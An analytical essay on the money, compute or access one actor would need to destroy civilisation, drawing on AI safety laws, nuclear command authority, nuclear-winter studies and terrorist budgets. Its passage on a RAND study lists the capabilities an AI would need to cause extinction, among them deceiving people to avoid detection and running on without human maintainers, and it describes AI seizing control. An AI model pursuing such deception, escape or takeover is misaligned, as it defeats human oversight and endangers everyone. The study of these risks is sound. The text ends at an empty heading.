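# Could One Actor With Enough Money, Compute or Access Destroy Civilisation? How the Thresholds Are Estimated

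## What does the question ask?

Research on global catastrophic risk covers events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, such as asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and, more recently, the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI). Part of this research concerns how much money, computing power ("compute") or privileged access a single actor would need to deliberately cause civilisation-scale destruction. Destruction on that scale would collapse organised society across most of the world, whether or not humanity survived. Privileged access is authority or entry that the public cannot buy, such as command of an arsenal, a post in a restricted laboratory or control of an AI model that its developer has not released.

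A threshold estimate gives the least money, compute, access, skill or time an actor would need to cause a stated harm. AI companies publish such thresholds, security analysts and academics build others, and American states have started to write related figures into law. The harms and attackers covered vary enormously.

### Feasibility, price and probability

Whether one actor could destroy civilisation involves three questions. Is the harm feasible with any amount of money, compute or access? What is the least an actor would need? How likely is it that someone will use that much to cause the harm? People who disagree about the danger are often answering different questions. For example, a physicist may show that the harm is possible without estimating how likely anyone is to cause it.

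Destroying civilisation can be feasible but very unlikely, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers prove that a machine would collapse civilisation, and that it would cost $400 billion and take 20,000 people 15 years to build. The harm is then feasible. Perhaps 30 governments could afford the machine. Say that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting the project in a given year, and that a project so large and slow has a 1 in 100 chance of being finished before rivals, defectors or a new government stop it. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.00003 successful projects a year, or about one every 33,000 years.

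Now let the price of the same machine fall to $400,000, with a staff of one. Perhaps 50 million people could raise the money. If only one in ten million of them tries in a given year, there are five attempts a year, and at the same odds of success the world gets one working machine every 20 years. The answer on feasibility has not changed at all, while the expected rate of disaster has risen more than 1,600-fold. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about the cheap version of the machine.)

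Risk analysts use much the same arithmetic. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a success does. Adding up the routes gives the total. Feasibility establishes only that P is above zero for somebody with an unlimited budget. Price acts on N, because it limits how many people could try, and also on P, because a richer attacker can buy better odds. Motive acts on N too, and a budget contains no information about motive. Anterola and colleagues are frank that the values they put into the formula for cyber attacks are their own illustrative guesses, so the formula is better as a way of keeping the questions apart than as a source of numbers.

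How likely a disaster is depends on whether anyone wants it and who already has the means, as well as on how much money, compute or access it would take. An actor may already have met even a high threshold for some other reason, as states did when they built nuclear arsenals to deter each other.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Most published thresholds concern harms far smaller than the end of civilisation, even when those harms are called "catastrophic". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. Its text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in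 a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 seems to have been negotiated more than calculated. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York also lowered the threshold in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the governor signed in December 2025 set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but an amended version signed in March 2026 adopted California's definition, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a law with a virtually identical definition, according to *Illinois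 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027.

Companies have also changed their thresholds. In August 2025, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had replaced this with California's definition. The June 2026 edition, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), contains no figure for deaths or dollars.

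OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, sets the figures at 50 deaths or $1 billion, and notes that the other document may define catastrophe differently. The dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 100.

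Above these thresholds, the definitions get vaguer. "Global catastrophe" has no sharp boundary, though past disasters give some sense of scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, and the Black Death perhaps 10%. Collapse, the level that matters for civilisation-scale destruction, has no agreed death toll. Extinction is the most severe level. Researchers also use the term "existential catastrophe" for extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so a collapse counts as existential only if humanity never recovers.

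| Rung | People harmed | Money | Share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | About 1 in 160 million |
| xAI, August 2025 (since dropped) | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | About 1 in 80 million |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Around 1 in a million |
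| Global catastrophe | No agreed figure | No agreed figure | 3 to 6% died in 1918 |
| Collapse of civilisation | No agreed figure | No agreed figure | Unknown; Europe lost 25 to 50% to the Black Death without collapsing |
| Extinction | Everyone | Not applicable | 100% |

A pandemic that killed the same share of people today as the influenza of 1918 would kill 240 to 480 million, roughly five to ten million times the number in the state laws, and organised society survived the 1918 pandemic. The laws' threshold therefore doesn't measure what would end a civilisation. A developer's finding that a model might pose a "catastrophic risk" under these laws can concern an event the size of a bad terrorist attack or industrial accident. The low threshold is still sensible, because the laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and those reports are most useful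 before anything very large has happened.

How much we can learn about large death tolls from small ones depends on the kind of harm. If an attacker must spend effort on every victim, killing 500 million people takes vastly greater means than killing 50. Harm that spreads by itself, as an epidemic does, may need much less extra effort per death. Death tolls are also an imperfect measure of collapse. Most people in medieval Europe were farmers. A modern society that depends on electricity and long supply chains might collapse at a lower death toll, or its wealth and knowledge might let it withstand a higher one.

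### Who counts as a single actor

A single actor is a person or body that can use its resources without the agreement of anyone independent of it. It can be an individual, with whatever he or she owns or commands, or an organisation under one leadership, such as a company, sect or armed group. A state acting through its government, agencies and armed forces is also a single actor. Two allied states are two actors unless one can give the other orders.

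The new laws define the actor differently. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts individuals, firms and any group of people acting in concert as "persons", but not governments. New York and California also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. These exclusions may be reasonable in state laws about companies, but they leave out some of the actors with the largest budgets and arsenals.

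People who obey an actor's orders count as part of that actor's means, like money, rather than as additional actors. Otherwise no general or cult leader could be a single actor, and the definition alone would rule out the possibility that one person already commands enough nuclear weapons. The estimate still has to account for obedience, because any subordinate can refuse, talk or blunder. If each of n people independently has a probability r of exposing or blocking the plan, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at one in 1,000, that chance is 98% for a plan that needs 20 people and 37% for one that needs 1,000. Real staff are not independent. Shared belief or fear can hold a large group together, and leaders can hide the purpose of the work from the people doing it, so the formula probably overstates how fragile the worst large conspiracies would be.

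AI matters to this question partly because software that does the work of staff lets an actor use fewer people, which leaves fewer who might refuse to take part. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to an AI system, according to the AI company Anthropic. The harm was data theft, which is far less severe than the destruction of civilisation, but the group did need less human labour to carry it out.

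The state laws also cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control and does harm by itself. But nobody has chosen to cause that harm, so the case falls under the question of a single actor only if someone deliberately used money or access to set it going.

### Why a threshold is not one number

A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training compute is the total computation used to create the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The California and New York laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, often measured in dollars per attempt or in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates.

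Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private and let customers send in requests, which allows the developers to add safeguards against misuse. xAI, for example, lists training the model to refuse harmful requests, standing instructions, and filters for dangerous topics. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and can remove its safeguards by doing so. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply their harm estimates by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service and potentially higher for open weights. A frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions, usually has to cover both theft of the weights and misuse of the service. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements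 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and treats the two risks as separate components.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools the person would otherwise have. The result depends on those baseline tools as well as on the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline when it measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical threats. Measuring the same model against last year's free models would show less uplift, even though a novice using it would be just as capable.

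Money, compute and access can partly substitute for one another. Money can rent compute and hire skilled people, and a thief or insider who gets hold of a model's weights has to pay only to run the model, not to train it. The AI company Magic has a threshold that combines several resources. Under its policy, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, one critical level is reached when an attacker with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The $1 million means little without the rest of the attacker profile (the stated assumptions about the attacker's money, skill, staff, equipment and time), because an expert might need less money and a beginner might fail with ten times as much.

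For a given harm and chance of success, say one in two, many combinations of money, compute, access, skill and time will be enough. The threshold is the set of combinations in which having less of any one ingredient would put the attacker below that chance. The lowest price can therefore be given only once the other ingredients are fixed. A head of state whose officers will obey a launch order may need almost no extra money, while an outsider may be unable to buy the same order at any price.

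Knowledge also can't fully substitute for physical capability. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that building a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise and overcoming significant physical barriers. An AI system that supplied the missing knowledge would not remove those barriers.

The boundary of what counts as a "frontier" model also moves. New York's original law counted a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one. The amended law dropped both the dollar figure and the distillation clause, Cooley reports. But xAI says distillation can reproduce advanced capabilities with "far fewer computational resources", so a capability that once required an enormous training run may later require much less compute.

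Defenders can make the threshold harder to reach. One of Meta's thresholds, in the collection by Jackson and colleagues, concerns an AI system that finds and exploits critical software flaws before defenders can find and repair them. Whether a system meets it therefore depends on how fast defenders work as well as on the attacker. California's legislators seem to have expected their own numbers to become outdated. SB 53 contains a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027.

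## What could destroy a civilisation, and does one person already control it?

The presidents of the United States and Russia come closest to already having individual power to cause civilisation-scale destruction. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia own almost nine-tenths of them. Neither president has to raise money, recruit staff or build anything, because earlier governments did all of that.

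### Who can order a launch

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this power to policy tradition more than to any statute. Harry Truman learned of the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945. The first memorandum he read about it took for granted that the military would use it on Japan, and the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the directive for the attack. Truman took control of nuclear use that August, probably in part because others had left him out of the planning. The National Security Council turned the practice into policy in 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024.

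Presidents have been unsure how far the power goes. In 1962 John F. Kennedy asked his military advisers in writing whether he could start a nuclear strike on the Communist bloc without first consulting the secretary of defense or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The answer was yes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president may ask for advice before ordering a nuclear strike but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The procedure is designed for speed. Missiles fired from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in about 15, so some analysts think a president under attack would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president has the same authority to strike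 first, when no missiles are on their way and there is plenty of time to consult others. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to restrict first use.

Outsiders know much less about Russia, and their accounts conflict. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly each have a terminal for nuclear orders, usually called a briefcase. Russian Life (2025) reports that the other two must confirm the president's order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, this is possible, but it is more likely that the two men only pass the order on, since neither the constitution nor military doctrine gives them a say. The Federation's older *Strategic Command and Control* states that the General Staff has direct access to the launch codes and can attack without political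 permission.

If the older account still holds, a launch doesn't strictly require the Russian president's consent, and if Russian Life is right, it requires more than his consent. This mattered during the coup attempt of August 1991, when the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his briefcase for three days. One of the plotters was the defence minister, who had his own briefcase.

### What the arsenal cost, and what the order costs

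*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put American spending on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices, or roughly $11 trillion today. The Congressional Budget Office expects the country's nuclear forces to cost another $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, but the president can order a launch at almost no extra cost.

The $5.5 trillion spent on America's arsenal is a sunk cost, money that can't be recovered, so it doesn't affect the cost of the next step. An outsider who wanted a similar arsenal would still need trillions of dollars and several decades. But causing the same harm could cost less, because much of the $5.5 trillion paid for submarines, warning systems and spare weapons meant to survive an enemy's first strike. An attacker who didn't care about deterrence could do without many of them.

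A launch order can also set off more weapons than the president commands. If one president attacks the other's country, that country will probably retaliate with its own arsenal, which the attacker did not pay for.

### Would the officers obey?

A president needs other people to carry out a nuclear launch, and they might refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that American service members must carry out all legal launch orders. They have some room to question whether an order is legal, because a strike must meet the laws of armed conflict, which require it to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

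Two cases from the 1970s give conflicting hints about whether subordinates would stop a president's launch order. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's last defence secretary, reportedly told commanders in 1974 to check any unusual order from the White House with him, although he had no legal power to block one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. A force that selects its crews for obedience will have fewer people who question a launch order.

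The formula for conspiracies, (1 − r)ⁿ, roughly shows how much the chance of refusal matters. Suppose that five senior officers stand between the president and the crews, and that any one of them could stop the order. The order gets through 59% of the time if each has a 1 in 10 chance of refusing, but only 3% of the time if each has an even chance. These values are invented, and nobody has good ones. The formula also works badly further down the chain, because the force has many separate crews and weapons so that an enemy can't stop it from firing, and a few refusals can't stop it either.

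Officers seem most likely to obey when warning systems show an attack under way. An unprovoked order to destroy a large part of the world would give them more time and more reason to object. So the president seems to be a single actor who cannot fully rely on officers to obey, and they are probably least likely to obey an order like this one. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the judgement of a few people whom the president can dismiss.

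### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

In the worst published estimates for nuclear war, most of the deaths come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), writing in *Nature Food*, linked models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the resulting famine. In their largest case, the United States and its allies fight Russia with about 4,400 nuclear weapons, producing 150 million tonnes of soot. The explosions kill about 360 million people, and more than 5 billion could then starve within two years. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

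Each step in that chain is open to dispute: how much of a city burns, how much soot rises high enough, how long it stays there and how people respond. The famine model assumes that international trade in food stops, which is plausible after such a war but far from certain. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons and found that the soot reaching the stratosphere was too little to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and his co-authors replied that the simulated area held too little fuel and that the fire simulation ended too soon. Large forest fires in Canada and Australia have since shown that smoke can climb into the stratosphere and stay for months, but those fires sent up about a million tonnes or less.

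In 1982, the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg asked Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, whether such weapons could kill everyone. Teller said that they could not kill "more than a quarter of the earth's population". A quarter of today's population is about 2 billion people, more than any past disaster has killed.

Without a nuclear winter, a large war would still wreck the governments, ports and industries of North America, Russia and much of Europe. Whether organised society would collapse across most of the world is less clear, because South America, Africa and much of Asia might escape direct attack. With a severe winter, collapse on that scale is easy to believe. The claim that one president can already end civilisation therefore depends largely on whether soot from the fires would cause such a winter.

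### Herman Kahn's price for a doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American think tank RAND, made an early attempt to put a price on destroying the world. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a hypothetical device whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn supposed for the sake of argument that the device would cost $10 billion.

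In a footnote quoted in Wellerstein's *Doomsday on the Cheap* (2013), Kahn guessed that a well-supported project begun in 1960 could build a doomsday machine by 1970 for between $10 billion and $100 billion. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, multiplies these figures by about ten to convert them to current prices. Kahn declined to guess what form the machine would take, and nobody can check a price without a design, so the estimate is best read as an expert's hunch. Adjusted for inflation, it is between 1 and 10% of what *Atomic Audit* found the United States had spent on its nuclear arsenal by 1996.

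Kahn returned to the subject in 1965 and asked how the danger would change with the price.

| Price of the machine (1965 dollars) | Kahn's judgement |
|---|---|
| About $10 | Destruction almost inevitable; only the date is in doubt |
| Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Not really any better |
| Several million to tens of millions | Much better, though the outlook is still very dark |
| 10 to 100 times more than that | Better by another order of magnitude |
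| $10 billion to $100 billion | Within reach of only the largest nations, and unlikely to be built before a crisis |

If a machine were cheap, he reasoned, the world contained enough blackmailers and psychopaths with the money to build one. If it cost billions, he thought motive as well as price would prevent it, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had too much to lose and neither would pay that much to give a few individuals such power over the whole world. He had worried that some colonel would take up the idea and ask for a machine, and was surprised that everyone rejected it. The Soviet Union did later build Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership, but by most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

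Wellerstein worries that the items at the expensive end of the table may not stay expensive. Nuclear weapons need large factories, which are hard to hide, while the cost of reading a human-sized genome fell from around $10 million to about $10,000 in four years. Reading a genome is a long way from making a weapon, and whether AI closes part of that gap has to be judged from the evidence on pathogens.

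### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

RAND (2024) assessed six global threats and hazards for the US government and judged that catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. Three of the think tank's researchers then focused on whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

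The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They started from the death of every human being and worked backwards to what would have to happen first. They didn't estimate how likely an AI system was to attempt this. They also didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, so their threshold is well above the one for civilisation-scale destruction.

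The researchers thought that even if an AI system somehow launched every nuclear warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter, because humans are too numerous and too spread out. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Pathogens came closer to causing extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer estimates that only a few thousand would be needed to revive the species. His team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach total lethality, but someone would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. In the report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team concluded that it could neither establish a likely extinction risk nor rule one out.

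The third scenario, malicious geoengineering, means deliberately overheating the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries. It would take a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would add. The researchers did not estimate the cost. Secret production on that scale would take something like a major world industry, so among single actors only a large state or a very large company could plausibly attempt it.

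In the researchers' view, an AI system would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get help and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running after the humans who maintain it are gone

They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident. But they thought someone might plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

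The list gets shorter when a human attacker uses AI as a tool, because the attacker supplies the objective. If the aim is collapse rather than extinction, the machines also don't have to keep running after their maintainers die, because the attacker doesn't have to kill every survivor. The attacker would still need to control physical systems and hide the work, and money or privileged access might provide both. The study is therefore less reassuring about the collapse of civilisation than about human extinction.

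The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It objected that a machine much cleverer than its designers need not limit itself to the three methods the researchers considered. It also argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI system that took control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

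The Rotterdam example is selective. A German army had already broken into the Netherlands, and Britain fought on after air raids that killed more than 40,000 people. A reader of the reply also objected that it changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study methods of killing, not routes to power. Even so, seizing control may require only a tiny fraction of the deaths that extinction would, and a study that counts only direct killing will miss that path.

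Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, he said he worries less about an AI taking existing nuclear weapons than about one that starts from almost nothing and makes its own, or something more advanced. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answers that appeals to an unfathomable intelligence are handwaving and that regulation needs a chain of physical evidence.

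Xing's demand is fair for anyone who wants to estimate a budget. Soares describes an actor whose means no one can list, so no one can work out what they would cost. His argument might still be right about feasibility, but we can't use it to tell whether a human attacker would need $1 million or $1 trillion.

### Could a cyberattack reach this scale?

NotPetya was probably the costliest cyberattack on record. The American and British governments say Russian military intelligence released this destructive software against Ukraine in 2017. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion, ten times the dollar threshold in California's law on catastrophic AI risk. Accidents have caused losses on a similar scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated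 direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies alone.

Insurers have imagined much worse, because many simultaneous claims could bankrupt them. *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack on the power grid that leaves 93 million Americans without electricity and costs between $243 billion and just over $1 trillion. In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years on average, and $16 trillion in the most extreme version.

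World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the worst Lloyd's scenario amounts to about 3% of five years' production. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and the country's institutions survived. The Lloyd's scenario is more than a thousand times as large as NotPetya, but still far short of collapse.

The financial damage from cyberattacks, however, is a poor guide to how many people they kill, which so far is very few. In one of the rare confirmed cases, a London hospital trust in 2025 linked a patient's death to delays after a ransomware attack on a blood-testing company. To kill on a civilisational scale, a cyberattack would probably have to cut electricity across several continents for months, until water, food and medicine ran out. Attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, but the operators restored it within hours by working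 the equipment by hand. Long outages would require physical damage to machinery that takes months or years to replace, and networks differ enough that an attack on one may not work on another.

AI could weaken some of these protections by letting one attacker work on many different systems at once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could within months be capable of taking over the internet and causing billions of dollars of damage. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press report, also cites experts who find this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Even if the warning is right, billions of dollars of damage would be comparable to what NotPetya caused.

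None of this proves that a ceiling exists, because insurers choose scenarios that help them set prices and reserves, and they have no reason to model the end of the insurance industry. But on present evidence, a cyberattack could most easily cause civilisation-scale damage by triggering something else, above all a nuclear war. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out in the Scripps News report that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet and built to much stricter standards. RAND likewise found that AI could not cause nuclear use "at present", but warned that this could change if governments put AI into the decision chain. An attacker who used a false warning to persuade a president to launch would not need control of the weapons.

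### Why mass death need not mean collapse

Europe kept its institutions through the Black Death. Kings went on collecting taxes, courts sat and priests held services. Wages rose because workers were scarce. England took well over two centuries to regain its earlier population, but it remained an organised society. A society can apparently survive losing a quarter or more of its members if the survivors still have food, tools, skills and an authority they accept.

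The Americas after 1492 are the counterexample. Disease, war and forced labour killed perhaps 90% of the population over the following century or so, and the Aztec and Inca states fell. Those states faced invaders while the epidemics were still spreading, so it is hard to say what the deaths alone would have done. A second shock during recovery seems to matter a great deal. The RAND report similarly argues that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, even if it was large enough to reproduce.

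Recovery from modern disasters has usually depended on outside help. Trams ran again in parts of Hiroshima within three days of the bomb, and the city regained its pre-war population in the 1950s, but the rest of Japan was there to send people and supplies. After a worldwide disaster, there might be no untouched region to send help. Humanity's long record of survival also does not prove that it would survive a future disaster. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

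Still, few disasters hit everywhere equally. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) looked for islands that could feed themselves after a sudden loss of sunlight and found that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland were among the best placed. Those countries also have universities, power stations and working governments. They would struggle without imported fuel, medicines and spare parts, and refugees or hostile fleets might arrive. But a population of millions with engineers and libraries would be much better placed to recover than the few thousand survivors in RAND's calculation. To make a collapse permanent, an attacker would have to reach such places too, or cause continuing harm through something like a lasting change in the climate or a disease that kept circulating.

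## What has money spent on mass harm bought in the past?

An actor who doesn't have an arsenal has to pay for the means of killing. The best records of such spending cover terrorist plots in Europe, the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Their budgets ranged from under $100 to probably billions of dollars. Deaths did not rise steadily with spending, and the deadliest case, the September 11 attacks, cost at most half a million dollars.

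| Case | Spending | People | Duration | Deaths | How solid the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 jihadi cells in Western Europe, 1994–2013 | Under $10,000 for three-quarters of them, over $20,000 for three (dollars of the time) | From one person to large networks | No average; about four months for one cell | None in most plots; 191 in the worst | Fair; they come from court records and the press |
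| September 11 attacks | $400,000–500,000 (about 2001 dollars) | 19 hijackers, plus organisers | Nearly two years | 2,977 | Good for the plot itself, but they leave out the training camps |
| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons | Millions of dollars (early 1990s dollars) | About a dozen leaders; 10,000 members in Japan | About five years | About 20, all from chemical attacks | Good for deaths, poor for money |
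| Soviet biological weapons, modern phase | Probably billions of dollars (no usable price year) | 30,000 to 60,000 | About 1973 to 1992 | None known from deliberate use; at least 66 from an accident | Poor; staff numbers are insiders' estimates |

### Cheap plots in Europe

*The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, uses court documents and press reports to examine 40 jihadi cells. These had the best-documented plans among the 110 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Thirty spent less than $10,000, including three that were stopped before spending anything. Five spent between $10,000 and $20,000, and three spent more. There was too little evidence to estimate spending for the other two.

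Oftedal's estimates include travel, training, weapons and rented rooms, but not the members' food and lodging. For plots that police broke up, she counted only the money already spent, so the finished attacks would have cost more. Her figures are not adjusted for inflation, and a dollar bought about 50% more in 1995 than in 2013.

Within this group, spending is a poor guide to deaths. The three most expensive plots were the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people; a bombing campaign in France in 1995 and 1996, whose deadliest attack killed eight; and a plan to attack a Christmas market in Strasbourg in 2000, which was never carried out.

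Two groups of attackers in Britain spent similar amounts, with very different results. The four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 killed 52 people and spent less than £8,000, according to the government's official account. Two years later, a junior doctor and an engineer spent £7,000 to £8,000 on attacks in London and at Glasgow airport. Their devices failed, and the only person who died was one of the attackers.

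Self-financed cells carried out their planned attacks more often than cells with outside funding, 53% (about ten of 19) against 21% (about four of 19). If funding made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance roughly one time in eleven, so the evidence is weak. But Oftedal gives a plausible explanation, which is that self-financed attacks tend to be simpler, involve fewer people and leave no money trail to known terrorists.

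Money still mattered to the plotters. In almost a third of the cases, the cell or one of its members was short of cash. The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people, lacked the money for a more powerful bomb. Attacks remained cheap after the rise of Islamic State. ICCT (2017), a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, found that most attacks in Europe did not need large sums and that petty crime helped pay for up to 40% of plots.

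### What the September 11 budget leaves out

The September 11 plot cost al-Qaida between $400,000 and $500,000. This figure is unusually reliable because about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. The 19 hijackers and their helpers moved the money over nearly two years, according to NDTV's *How Al-Qaeda Financed The 9/11 Hijackers Over Nearly 2 Years*.

The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* did not count the camps where al-Qaida selected and trained the hijackers as part of the plot's cost, because the camps existed independently of it. The CIA estimated that al-Qaida spent about $30 million a year before the attacks, so the plot cost less than 2% of one year's spending. A new group with $500,000 but no camps, recruits or contacts could not expect the same result. As with the American president's launch order, the final step cost little because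 earlier spending had made it possible.

The price also depended on the defences of the time. Airlines have since strengthened cockpit doors, and passengers no longer assume that hijackers want to land the plane. The same $500,000 would probably do much less harm today.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than the European cells and wanted to kill far more people. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties there. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse, and after the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections he decided to hasten it.

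Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Nobody has established how much it spent in total. In 1995, US Senate investigators put the cult's entire assets at around $1 billion, but that figure is doubtful and a poor guide to its spending on weapons.

Aum began its biological programme in 1990. The cult repeatedly tried to attack people with biological weapons, but there are no known victims. The authorities didn't notice the attempts at the time, and members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects. Its chemical weapons killed eight people in an attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. Jean Pascal Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* records that the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500.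 About five years of work and millions of dollars led to 21 deaths, roughly a ninth as many as the Madrid bombings caused.

Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons.

### Why the money bought so little

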